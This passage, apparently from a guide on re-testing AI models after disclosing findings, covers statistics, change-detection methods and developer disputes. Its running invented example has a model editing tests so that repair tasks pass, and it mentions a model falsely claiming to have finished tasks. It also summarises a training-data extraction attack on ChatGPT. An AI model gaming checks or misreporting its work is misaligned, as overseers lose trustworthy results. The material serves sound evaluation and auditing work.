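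Developers can also remove the controls that testers use. Many older tests set the "temperature", which controls how random the model's word choices are. Anthropic removed this setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and that version returns an error to any program that tries to use the setting. A researcher who wants to repeat an old test exactly therefore needs an older version of the API as well as the older model.

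For anyone to fully check an old finding, the developer would have to save the weights together with the system prompt, filters, tools and settings in use at the time. The prompt is only text, so it takes almost no space to store. Filters take more work because some are AI models with their own weights, and somebody has to keep those running too.

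## Telling a changed model from chance variation

When a re-run gives a lower rate than the original test, the model may have changed, or the difference may be due to chance. In the invented example, the model edited the tests in 12 of 200 attempts on 2 March and in none of 40 on 20 April. If its behavior had stayed the same, the 12 bad attempts would fall at random among all 240, and the later 40 would contain none of them about 11% of the time. (The earlier figure of 8% treats 6% as the exact true rate, while 11% allows for the fact that 6% is an estimate.) These results are therefore too weak to support a claim that the model changed.

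### Comparing two rates

Suppose the team also gave the model some harder repair tasks, on which it cheats more often. It edited the tests in 18 of 60 attempts before the notice and in 4 of 60 after it. A two-proportion test gives the probability of so large a difference if nothing had changed:

1. The two rates are 18/60 = 0.300 and 4/60 = 0.067, so the difference is 0.233.
2. If nothing changed, both batches have the same true rate. The best estimate of it is the pooled rate, (18 + 4)/(60 + 60) = 0.183.
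3. The standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance alone, is √(0.183 × 0.817 × (1/60 + 1/60)) = 0.071.
4. Dividing the difference by the standard error gives z = 0.233/0.071, or about 3.3.
5. By chance, z would be at least this far from zero, in either direction, about once in 1,000 comparisons (p ≈ 0.001).

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the drop, but the size of the drop is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 37 percentage points, so the rate may have fallen by a third or almost to zero.

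The test assumes that the team used the same settings and grading both times and chose the number of attempts in advance. A team that keeps testing until the difference looks convincing will get false alarms more often than the p-value indicates. The batches need to be large enough for the approximation in step 5, and a common rule is to have at least five expected bad attempts in each. Here the expected number is 11. For smaller counts, Fisher's exact test calculates the probability directly, as in the 11% above. For counts of 18 and 4, it gives a p-value of about 0.002.

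The attempts also have to be independent, and this is the easiest assumption to break. Suppose each batch has ten attempts on each of six prompts, and the team uses different prompts the second time. Attempts on the same prompt tend to have similar results, so these 60 attempts provide less information than attempts on 60 separate prompts. If the correlation between attempts on the same prompt is 0.2, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Each batch then provides as much information as about 21 independent attempts, so z falls to about 2.0 and the p-value rises to about 0.05. The team can avoid most of this problem by reusing the same prompts and comparing the batches prompt by prompt.

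### When the behavior is rare

If a model misbehaves at a true rate p, the probability of seeing no misbehavior in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. At a true rate of 1%, 100 attempts will produce no misbehavior about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). To rule out a given rate with 95% confidence, a team needs enough attempts without misbehavior to bring this probability below 5%.

| True rate | Chance that 100 attempts show nothing | Clean attempts needed to rule it out |
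|---|---|---|
| 10% | Less than 0.01% | 29 |
| 6% | 0.2% | 49 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

To rule out a low rate of misbehavior with 95% confidence, the number of clean attempts needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate. The 40 clean attempts on 20 April rule out only rates above about 7%, so the rate could still be the 6% the team first measured. Nine more clean attempts would have ruled out 6% too.

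A re-run may rule out a given rate of misbehavior without showing that the model changed. Suppose the model misbehaves in 3 of 300 attempts before the notice and in 0 of 300 after it. The second batch rules out a rate of 1% or more. But if the three bad attempts had fallen at random among all 600, there is about a 12% chance that all three would be in the first batch, so the true rate could have been well below 1% throughout. With equal batches and no misbehavior in the re-run, the team needs at least six bad attempts in the first batch to get a two-sided p-value below 0.05. At a rate of 1%, that takes about 600 attempts before the notice.

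### A changed habit that looked like lost ability

A very small p-value shows that a model's answers changed, but not what the change means. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a widely read study, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The first version tested the models on whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 got 97.6% right in March and 2.4% in June. The difference is clear without a statistical test, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become worse.

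Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers (numbers that aren't prime) on the same snapshots. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it was composite. On a test made up only of primes, the March version would therefore score close to 100% and the June version close to 0%, even if neither could tell primes from composites.

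Chen and colleagues later tested the models on 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% in the June version, which is about what guessing would achieve, and that version called 98.7% of the numbers composite. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to GPT-4 no longer following the instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

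The revised figures support the criticism of the original test but don't fully support the critics' view that the March version was only guessing. If that version still got about 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to reach 84% overall. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in their range, many of which are even or end in 5. The March version apparently classified some of these easier composites correctly without guessing.

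A test of misbehavior can show an improvement when the model may only have switched to a different error. Suppose a team finds that a model falsely claims to have finished tasks, and tests this only on tasks that can't be finished. After an update, the model says "I could not finish" every time. The measured rate of false claims falls to zero, but the model may now say this about tasks it did finish. To detect that, the team has to include some tasks the model can complete and run them both before and after it privately reports the finding.

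### Control prompts

Control prompts are unrelated to the finding. The team can run them before and after the notice to see whether the model's other behavior also changed. They differ from the reworded prompts described earlier, which show whether a fix is narrow.

The controls need a feature that varies from answer to answer and that a program can easily count. In the invented example, the team asks for travel advice and recipes, and counts how many answers contain a bulleted list. Since nobody has to read these answers, the team can run 300 attempts each time. The table shows what the team might see after a targeted fix and after a general update that changed many behaviors.

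| Prompts | Before the notice | After a targeted fix | After a general update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair tasks: model edits the tests | 18 of 60 (30%) | 4 of 60 (7%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| Controls: answer contains a bulleted list | 165 of 300 (55%) | 158 of 300 (53%) | 96 of 300 (32%) |

The cheating rate falls by the same amount after the targeted fix and after the general update. Results on the controls barely change after the targeted fix (p ≈ 0.57), but they change far more than chance would explain after the general update (z ≈ 5.7).

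The team should compare the two drops directly. It isn't enough for only one to be statistically significant, because the test could have missed a real shift in the controls. After the targeted fix, the drops are 23.3 and 2.3 percentage points. The 21-point gap has a standard error of about 7.9, which gives z ≈ 2.7 and p ≈ 0.008. With similar rates but only 60 control attempts in each batch, p would be about 0.06, so a small control set can leave the result inconclusive.

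Stable controls suggest that the developer changed something limited, such as a filter or a line in the system prompt. Shifted controls are harder to interpret, because retraining a model to remove one behavior usually changes others. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) trained a small Llama model on programming examples and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. A statistical test detected a shift in its continuations. A deliberate repair made by retraining could therefore look like a general update.

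### Comparing whole answers

Some methods test only whether the model's answers to harmless prompts have shifted since an earlier date, not whether the reported behavior has changed. They can reveal a change even when the misbehavior is too rare to measure at both dates.

Reading a version code from the API would be simpler, if developers supplied a reliable one. OpenAI's API can return a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration behind an answer. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) analyzed 69,600 of these codes, collected over two months for six model names. They concluded that no endpoint (the address at which a company serves a model), including those for dated snapshots, was stable enough for the code to identify the system someone had tested.

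Model Equality Testing, a method from Gao and colleagues, compares batches of answers from two sources, such as two companies or one API on two dates, using only the text. In their main simulations, each batch contained about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. The test compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match. If the same model produced both batches, answers from different batches should match about as well as answers within a batch. The test statistic is the average match within the first batch, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between answers from different batches.

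A permutation test gives a p-value for the difference between the two batches. The team mixes the batches, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a split gives a difference at least as large as the observed one.

In simulations with models that the researchers had quantized (stored at lower numerical precision) or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their word choices), the test detected the change 77.4% of the time in the median case. It was much weaker at detecting mild quantization. In the summer of 2024, the researchers compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and 11 failed the test. Some of those 11 differed from the published weights as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

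Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models*, which applied the test to three shadow APIs, warns that a pass covers only the prompts used and doesn't certify the model behind the API.

### Tracking log probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability before it picks one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities. These carry more information than the chosen token, because they can shift slightly while the token stays the same.

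Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. The log probabilities vary a little even between identical requests, so the researchers average them over several requests at each date. The test statistic is the absolute difference between the two dates' averages for each token, averaged over all tokens. A permutation test again gives the p-value.

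In a benchmark of deliberately altered models, this method could detect a single step of additional training. It also did much better overall than Model Equality Testing, partly because the benchmark contains many very small changes. The researchers estimate that checking a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

They then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. To avoid false alarms, they counted a shift only if it was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. No provider confirmed any of these changes. When the researchers asked four of the providers about earlier cases, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't answer.

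Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because roughly four in five of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host such models. But these endpoints also changed more often, about once a year each, compared with about once every four years for the rest. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes. So when a team tests an open-weight model through a hosting company, the hosted version may change even if the published file doesn't.

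The method's main limit is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, returned them. Companies can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

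### Prompts with two nearly equal answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026), from the same research group, describes a method that doesn't need log probabilities. The method looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the answer. At temperature zero, a model normally gives its most likely token every time, but on a border input it switches between the tied tokens. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie.

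The researchers find border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They collect 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, and later collect three new answers to each. They then measure how far apart the two sets of answers are on each prompt and average the result over all five. They do this because the simplest test, which counts any token that appears on only one of the two dates as evidence of a change, would often be wrong with so few new answers. An unchanged model with two equally likely tokens gives the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time.

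Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes on eight. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirms that one of these changes occurred on 29 January, when the company redirected a Mistral model to an entirely different one. Hourly monitoring would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

The researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. A border input for one model usually isn't one for another, so a team can find these prompts only while the old version is still running. The method works best at temperature zero, which testers can't request from the newest version of Anthropic's API.

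### Detecting a changed system prompt

Kröger and Barkett (*Don't Change My View*, 2025) tested a method for detecting when a company has edited a chatbot's system prompt to push a religious or political view. They asked a few open questions about the topic several times each, and used a separate program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They averaged these lists for each date and measured how similar the two averages were. They then used a permutation test, shuffling separately for each question, to check whether the similarity was lower than chance would explain.

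In a political experiment, researchers altered system prompts to tell the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not mention it. Across three models, their test detected 185 of 186 alterations and raised 2 false alarms in 114 comparisons where the prompt was unchanged. It also made no errors in 50 comparisons based on a real system prompt for xAI's Grok 4. These are good results, but the researchers knew that only the system prompt had changed. With a live chatbot, new weights or a new filter could produce the same signal.

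A team can narrow down the cause by asking the same questions through the API with its own system prompt. If the app's answers shift and the API's don't, the cause is probably something the company added to the app.

Repeated testing also raises the number of false alarms. A team that tests weekly through a 90-day notice period, and counts any p-value below 0.05 as a change, has roughly an even chance of at least one false alarm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this by adding up the evidence from successive tests and declaring a change only when the total passes a set threshold. The system sends 800 short requests for each check. In trials, it detected a replaced model at the next check but needed 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6.

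### Why a change after notice may have another cause

None of these methods shows why a system changed. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues detected a change in a model hosted by Parasail. The company explained that it had moved the model to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

Like new releases, such changes can fall within a notice period by coincidence. The 37 suspected changes in the log-probability study average 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, an endpoint has about a 19% chance of at least one in any 90 days. For Fireworks endpoints, which changed most often, the chance is about 42%. So a team that sent notices about five unrelated models could expect about one to change before publication, even if every developer ignored the notice.

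A developer may also fix the reported behavior for reasons unrelated to the report. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o unusually eager to agree with users. Users noticed, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days without changing the model's name, according to Ristea and Mavroudis. If a team had measured this behavior during those four days, sent a private report and repeated its test a week later, it would have found a large and statistically significant drop, even if nobody at OpenAI had read the report.

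Daily checks can show when the change began. If it began before the notice, the notice didn't cause it. If it began a day after the notice and affected the reported behavior but not the controls, the most likely explanation is a response to the notice, though only the developer can confirm that.

### The baseline has to come before the notice

Every test in this section compares the present system with an earlier one, so the team needs answers from the system before any change. The table lists what a team would need to collect before sending the notice.

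| Method | Baseline | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two-proportion test | Graded attempts on the reported, reworded and control prompts | Depends on the task |
| Model Equality Testing | About 10 answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts | Less than $1 per audit |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities from repeated one-letter requests | $0.14 a year if hourly |
| Border inputs | A search for about five suitable prompts, then 50 answers to each | Less than 1 cent on average |
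| System-prompt test | Several answers to each of about five questions | Not reported |
| Multiple-choice probes | 1,000 answers to each of five questions | $0.06 to $0.96 |

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed the last method, in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, to check companies that resell access to AI models. They repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list, for example of numbers or colors, because models have different favorites. A chi-squared test then shows whether the counts of each choice differ from a stored baseline. Once the baseline exists, each check takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. With 50 answers per question, the method made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time for those models. It can also give a positive result when only the system prompt or the settings have changed.

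It helps to collect the baseline twice, a few days apart, before notifying the developer. If the two batches already differ, the system was unstable or had changed before notice, and a later difference is weaker evidence of a change made after it. In Leshin and colleagues' study, the host DeepInfra varied so much in November 2025 that nearly every check of one model there registered as a change. With only a single baseline from such a host, any re-run would look like evidence of an update.

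The team should also keep the harmless control prompts out of the notice. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a company that knows which prompts a tester will use could adjust a new configuration to give the old answers to them. Even without that intention, a developer who trains on the prompts in a report will change the model's answers to them. The developer doesn't need the control prompts to fix the problem, so withholding them doesn't harm users.

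The team can collect a baseline from downloaded open weights at any time, but not from a company's hosted version of them. If the team is testing a hosted model and doesn't think of a baseline until after it sends its notice on 9 March, it can still collect one that afternoon. That baseline will help the team detect later changes, but the team can't use it to tell whether the system had already changed since the test on 2 March.

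## How developers dispute findings about earlier versions

In the invented example, suppose the developer reads the paper on 7 June, tries the published prompts on its current model and sees no edited tests. The developer can truthfully say that the problem doesn't occur, and the team can still be right that it occurred in 6% of attempts on 2 March, because they tested different versions of the model.

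An objection refutes a finding if the two can't both be true. If they can, the objection may still limit the finding's scope, for example to an older version. The table applies this distinction to four common objections.

| Objection | Refutes the finding if | Only limits its scope if | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is already fixed | The researchers claimed that the product still misbehaves | They claimed that it misbehaved on the test date | The date of the fix, and the developer's own rates before and after it |
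| The version is out of date | They attributed the result to a version they hadn't tested | They named the version they tested | The same test on both versions |
| They tested the wrong product or settings | The behavior can't occur in the product or settings they named | Some real users have the tested settings | The settings used, the defaults at the time, and a test with the disputed setting changed |
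| We cannot reproduce it | A large re-run on the original system shows that the result was an error | The developer tested another version or made few attempts | The developer's version, settings, prompts and number of attempts |

A developer could also receive private notice of misaligned behavior (a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend), change the model and then dispute the finding. There is no confirmed case of that whole sequence. The disputes below concern a privacy flaw, errors in face analysis and missing safety alerts, but developers could raise the same objections about misaligned behavior.

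### The problem is already fixed

A developer that says it has fixed a problem usually isn't denying that the problem existed. But if the developer fixed an app in April, a team that writes in June that the app "edits users' tests" is wrong. The team could instead write that the app edited users' tests on 2 March, which is still true after the fix.

A developer can fix a behavior without admitting that it was a problem. Anthropic blocked the technique in Amazon's report while maintaining that the behavior was routine. The most useful evidence is the developer's own measurements from before and after the change. If the developer ran the team's prompts and found misbehavior 5% of the time on the old system and 0% on the new one, those results would confirm both the finding and the fix. If it publishes only the 0%, outsiders learn nothing about the old system.

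Nasr, Carlini and colleagues discovered in 2023 that ChatGPT could output its training data, and OpenAI fixed the flaw before they published the finding in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. The researchers used an unusual kind of prompt to recover more than 10,000 different passages from GPT-3.5, then a model behind ChatGPT, with about $200 worth of requests. Some passages contained real people's contact details.

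The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023 but didn't recognize the output as training data until 31 July, according to their blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. They notified OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. In the paper, they thank OpenAI for helping to mitigate the flaw but don't give the date of the fix.

404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that ChatGPT refused the request when a reporter tried the method after the paper came out. The reporter could still check part of the claim, because he found passages from the published outputs word for word on the open web.

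### Matching outputs to outside text

Nasr and colleagues couldn't see OpenAI's training data, so they combined four public collections of training text, mostly from the web, into a nine-terabyte database and searched it for the model's outputs. They counted an output as copied only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. They chose that length after checking news articles written after the collections were compiled. Apart from quotations, the articles had no overlap with the database longer than 25 tokens, and the researchers doubled that number to be safe.

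Some matches were much longer than 50 tokens, and the longest was more than 4,000 characters. A model is extremely unlikely to reproduce such a passage by chance. If the passage was online before the model's training, the model almost certainly learned it from there or from another copy. A reader can check this with the saved output and a search engine, even if the model has since changed.

The database also missed many copies, so the researchers' total is a lower bound. They searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them online, compared with 70 in the database.

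A match with web text doesn't by itself prove that GPT-3.5 produced the passages, since a dishonest researcher could have copied them. But other evidence makes copying implausible. Several people had independently noticed the same odd behavior in early August 2023, before OpenAI received the notice, although they didn't realize that the text came from the training data. OpenAI also worked with the researchers on the fix, which would have been strange if the behavior had never occurred.

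The researchers also ran a test that didn't rely on the flaw. They gave a related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the opening of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered. It produced the exact next 50 tokens in 75% of cases. The chat model did so in only 3.5% of cases, although it had already produced the same passages when prompted in the unusual way. Repairing the chat model wouldn't change the related model's result.

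Reported rates are harder to check after the fix. Nasr and colleagues reported that 16.9% of the outputs they examined for personal information contained personal information the model had memorized. A reader can confirm that a printed passage is copied, but needs all the examined outputs to recount the percentage.

Other kinds of misbehavior also leave something that readers can check without the model. If a model invents a software package, readers can look for it in the public package registry. In the hypothetical example, they can compare the saved program with the original to see whether the model changed the tests. If a team reports that a model was manipulative, there may be nothing to check outside the conversation, so readers have to judge the saved text.

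### Why a fixed method can leave the problem behind

The researchers point out in their blog post that a filter for their kind of prompt would be only a narrow fix. The model would still have memorized its training data, and somebody might find another way to extract it.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later described two other attacks, which recovered thousands of training examples from popular commercial models. "We have fixed it" was therefore a fair answer to the claim that the 2023 method worked on ChatGPT, but it wouldn't have answered the broader claim that commercial chat models memorize text that outsiders can extract.

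A developer's response can also discourage people from repeating a test. A later 404 Media article reported that ChatGPT had begun flagging requests like the researchers' as violations of its terms. Someone who gets that warning learns that OpenAI restricts the request, but not how the 2023 model would have answered it.

### The version is out of date

Companies that sell face-analysis software raised the question of versions several years before ChatGPT existed. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured how accurately products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (which sells Face++) identified people's gender from photographs, and compared the results by gender and skin type.

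All three companies released new API versions within seven months of the audit. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the companies' products as they stood in August 2018, using the same photographs, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. The gap in accuracy between men and women had narrowed at every company. Darker-skinned women saw the biggest improvement, with error rates falling by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, according to a summary of the paper.

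By August 2018, any of the three companies could fairly object if someone quoted the original figures as a description of its current product. But the improvement doesn't contradict those figures, since an error rate can't fall by 17.7 points unless it was at least 17.7% to begin with. Buolamwini worked on both audits, so the second isn't fully independent confirmation of the first. The companies could provide independent confirmation by publishing their own results for the old versions.

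Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon's Rekognition, which wasn't in the first audit. It misclassified women as men 19% of the time and darker-skinned women as men 31% of the time, VentureBeat reported, while Microsoft's updated product made this mistake with 1.5% of darker-skinned women. Amazon disputed the results, saying it had tested an updated version of Rekognition and found "no difference" in the accuracy of gender classification across ethnicities.

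If Amazon released its update after August 2018, both results could be correct, and Amazon's reply would only mean that the audit's findings apply to an older version. The results are harder to reconcile if the update was already in use when the researchers ran their test.

Even then, Amazon's statement wouldn't contradict all of the audit. Software that misclassified 19% of women in every ethnic group, and no men, would be much less accurate for women, but its overall error rate would be the same for every ethnicity if each group had the same share of women. Amazon also compared ethnicities, while the researchers compared skin types. Somebody could settle the dispute by running the audit's photographs through both versions and reporting the errors separately for men and women of each skin type.

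### The wrong product or the wrong settings

Amazon also objected that the researchers had tested the wrong thing. AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* called the paper misleading. According to a longer extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, one reason was that the researchers wrote about weaknesses in "facial recognition products" but tested facial analysis, which Amazon describes as a separate tool.

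Facial analysis estimates attributes such as gender, while facial recognition compares a face with other faces to find a match. Amazon's objection is a good answer to anyone who cites the audit as proof that Rekognition matches darker-skinned women to the wrong people, because supporting that claim would require a test of face matching. The objection doesn't affect the claim that Rekognition often got these women's gender wrong.

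Amazon complained that the paper didn't make clear which confidence threshold the researchers had used. Face-analysis software can attach a confidence score to each answer, and customers can ignore answers that score below a threshold they choose. If most of the wrong answers had low scores, customers with a high threshold would have seen fewer mistakes.

Researchers can answer this objection without the old software if they saved the scores. They can recount the errors at any threshold, but they also need to report how many photographs no longer get an answer, because a strict threshold could make the software look accurate by excluding difficult faces.

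Amazon had a similar dispute with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in 2018. The ACLU used Rekognition to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots at a confidence threshold of 80%. GeekWire reported that Matt Wood of Amazon compared the ACLU's criticism to blaming an oven for a burnt pizza when someone had set the wrong temperature.

Whether Wood's objection refutes the ACLU's result depends on what the result is taken to show. If the default threshold is 80%, the test shows how the product performs as delivered, but not what results police get if they use a much higher threshold. Re-running the test at the higher threshold would show how much the setting mattered, though someone would still have to find out which setting police use.

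### ChatGPT for Teens and the three-hour rule

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra instructions, filters, settings and interface features for users aged 13 to 17. The nonprofit Common Sense Media had just finished testing ChatGPT on teen accounts. If it had published only those results, OpenAI could have objected that they came from an old version. Instead, the testers repeated the same prompts after the launch and checked that their accounts had the new features.

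Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each of two test windows, 13 July to 17 August and 25 August to 28 September. The organization rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for children, partly because of its alerts to parents.

A parent can link an account to a teen's and receive an alert if OpenAI detects a danger such as suicidal thoughts. An OpenAI manager told Engadget (*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*) that an employee reviews all flagged content first and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour. The testers ran long series of prompts on established accounts and held short conversations on more than a dozen new ones.

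| Test | Amount of testing | Alerts received |
|---|---|---|
| Established account, before launch | 990 prompts, 541 of them warranting crisis resources | 2, one after three hours and one after three days |
| Separate account, after launch | 450 prompts, 251 of them warranting crisis resources | 2, each within an hour of testing on the topic |
| New accounts | Under 5 minutes to 60 minutes of explicit conversation on each | None |

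Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations, and that a teen's first disclosure may not trigger an alert. Before publishing, it sent OpenAI a draft for factual review. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before they can produce alerts, and later added this requirement to a help page.

The testers then checked their new accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. They explained this in an editorial note and stood by their interpretation. OpenAI still disputed the report when it came out on 7 October. In a statement to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), the company said that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete" and that, if so, the tests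 wouldn't establish whether the alerts work as designed.

OpenAI is right that the lack of an alert on accounts linked for less than three hours doesn't show whether its system can recognize a crisis. But the finding still matters to families, because a parent who links the accounts in the afternoon without knowing about the delay may wrongly expect an alert that evening.

The delay can't explain the missing alerts for accounts that had been linked for longer. The strength of that evidence depends on how many such accounts there were, and the editorial note says only "some". If a working system would alert the parent half the time after such a conversation, six accounts without an alert would be unlikely (1.6%), but two would not be surprising (25%).

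This calculation assumes that each account had a separate chance of producing an alert. OpenAI told Engadget that a technical issue may also have delayed messages. A single fault could have blocked alerts for every account on the same day. The test would then show that alerts failed that day, but not how often they normally fail. OpenAI could help settle this by saying when the fault occurred and whether its system flagged the conversations.

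Common Sense Media's explanation also needs more evidence. The accounts that produced alerts had more history than the new accounts, but they had probably been linked for longer too, so either difference could explain the result. The testers could check which one mattered by linking an account, using it only for homework for several weeks, and then having a conversation about a crisis. The report also dates the test behind one alert to 28 August, three days after the second window opened, so that account didn't have weeks of history unless the testers had used it earlier.

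OpenAI didn't turn on the new eating-disorder alerts until 10 September, more than two weeks into the second window. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, Common Sense Media says OpenAI had confirmed before testing that the teen features were fully launched. Half of the new accounts were for imaginary teens with eating disorders. Any conversations on those accounts before 10 September couldn't have tested the new alerts, so readers need the date of each conversation.

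The help page changed too, so someone who finds the three-hour rule there today might wrongly assume that the testers ignored published instructions. Only a dated copy from the time of the test can show what they could have known. At the August launch, Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* listed the time an alert takes to reach parents among the things the organization didn't know.

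Sending OpenAI the draft made the finding more precise, because the three-hour rule came up before publication. With a few more days of work, Common Sense Media could also have repeated the test on accounts that had been linked for a full day, which would have answered OpenAI's main objection.

Both sides also have interests that may affect how much readers trust their accounts. OpenAI is defending its product, and KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* reports that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies. Even so, the linking times would be informative whoever supplied them.

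### What changed between the test windows

The three-hour rule applies only to alerts and has no bearing on what ChatGPT told the teens, which the assessment tested separately. Child psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that warranted a crisis response, and the testers ran them in both testing windows on linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Feature of the answer | Before launch | After launch |
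|---|---|---|
| Names a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Refers to a specific type of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gives a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Suggests involving a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Uses urgent language | 88% | 78% |
| Ends with a question | 28% | 2% |

The results show how ChatGPT answered teens in each testing period, but they don't show that the teen features caused the differences. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between July and late September, and that its test couldn't separate the effects of such a change from those of the new settings.

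A new model or a new system prompt could have produced the other changes in the answers. On the same prompts, answers became about half as long but harder to read, rising from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level. The share of answers naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts but rose from 4% to 58% on substance-use prompts.

If the testers had run the same prompts on adult accounts in both windows, and only the teen accounts' results had changed, the teen features would have been the likely cause. But they used adult accounts only in the second window, mainly to see whether ChatGPT would recognize an underage user. OpenAI could still help identify the cause by disclosing which models served teen accounts on which dates.

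If OpenAI did change the model, that would weaken the claim that ChatGPT for Teens made crisis answers worse, but not the claim that only 23% of the answers in the second window named a hotline. A parent deciding whether a child should use the product mainly needs the second claim, while an engineer trying to improve the answers needs to know the cause.

Results about the same product can also go out of date. Common Sense Media found in November 2025 that alerts took from 24 to more than 48 hours, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. The two alerts after the August 2026 launch arrived within an hour of testing. OpenAI could fairly object if someone cited the older delays as current, even though two alerts are too few to establish a typical time.

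### We cannot reproduce it

A developer that can't reproduce a finding may have run a different test. Amazon said the face-analysis audit didn't match its "own extensive testing", but a company can test extensively and still miss errors that affect a small part of its test set. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing set of face photographs and 86.2% of another.

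Suppose software makes mistakes on 1% of lighter-skinned faces and 20% of darker-skinned faces. Its overall error rate would be about 3.6% on a test set in which 86.2% of the faces are lighter-skinned. The company's report of more than 96% accuracy and the researchers' report that the software failed on one darker-skinned face in five would both be true.

The number of attempts also matters. In the invented example, if the developer saw no misbehavior in 20 attempts, that would be only weak evidence against a rate of 6%, but seeing none in 200 attempts on the original system would be strong evidence.

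Even a large re-run is persuasive only if the developer has restored the old system prompt, filters and tools as well as the weights. If the developer no longer has the March system, "we cannot reproduce it" is not evidence for or against the team's finding.

The developer's request logs could be better evidence than a re-run. The team's 200 requests passed through the developer's servers, so if the logs still exist, the developer can check which answers it sent and which version produced them. It could then confirm that the 12 answers were genuine, or show that the team had reached a different model or misread the results. The developer may not keep logs for long, so a team that expects a dispute can include the request times and identifiers in its notice and ask the developer to preserve the matching entries.

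## Recording the affected version and preserving the evidence

A developer can find a team's requests in its logs only if the team knows when it sent them and from which account. Researchers often leave out details like these. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a systematic review, found that 39% of the studies it covered gave the date of their queries and fewer than 4% gave the location. Fewer than half published the chatbot's full answers. A team can easily save these details on the day of the test but may be unable to recover them later.

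### What to record

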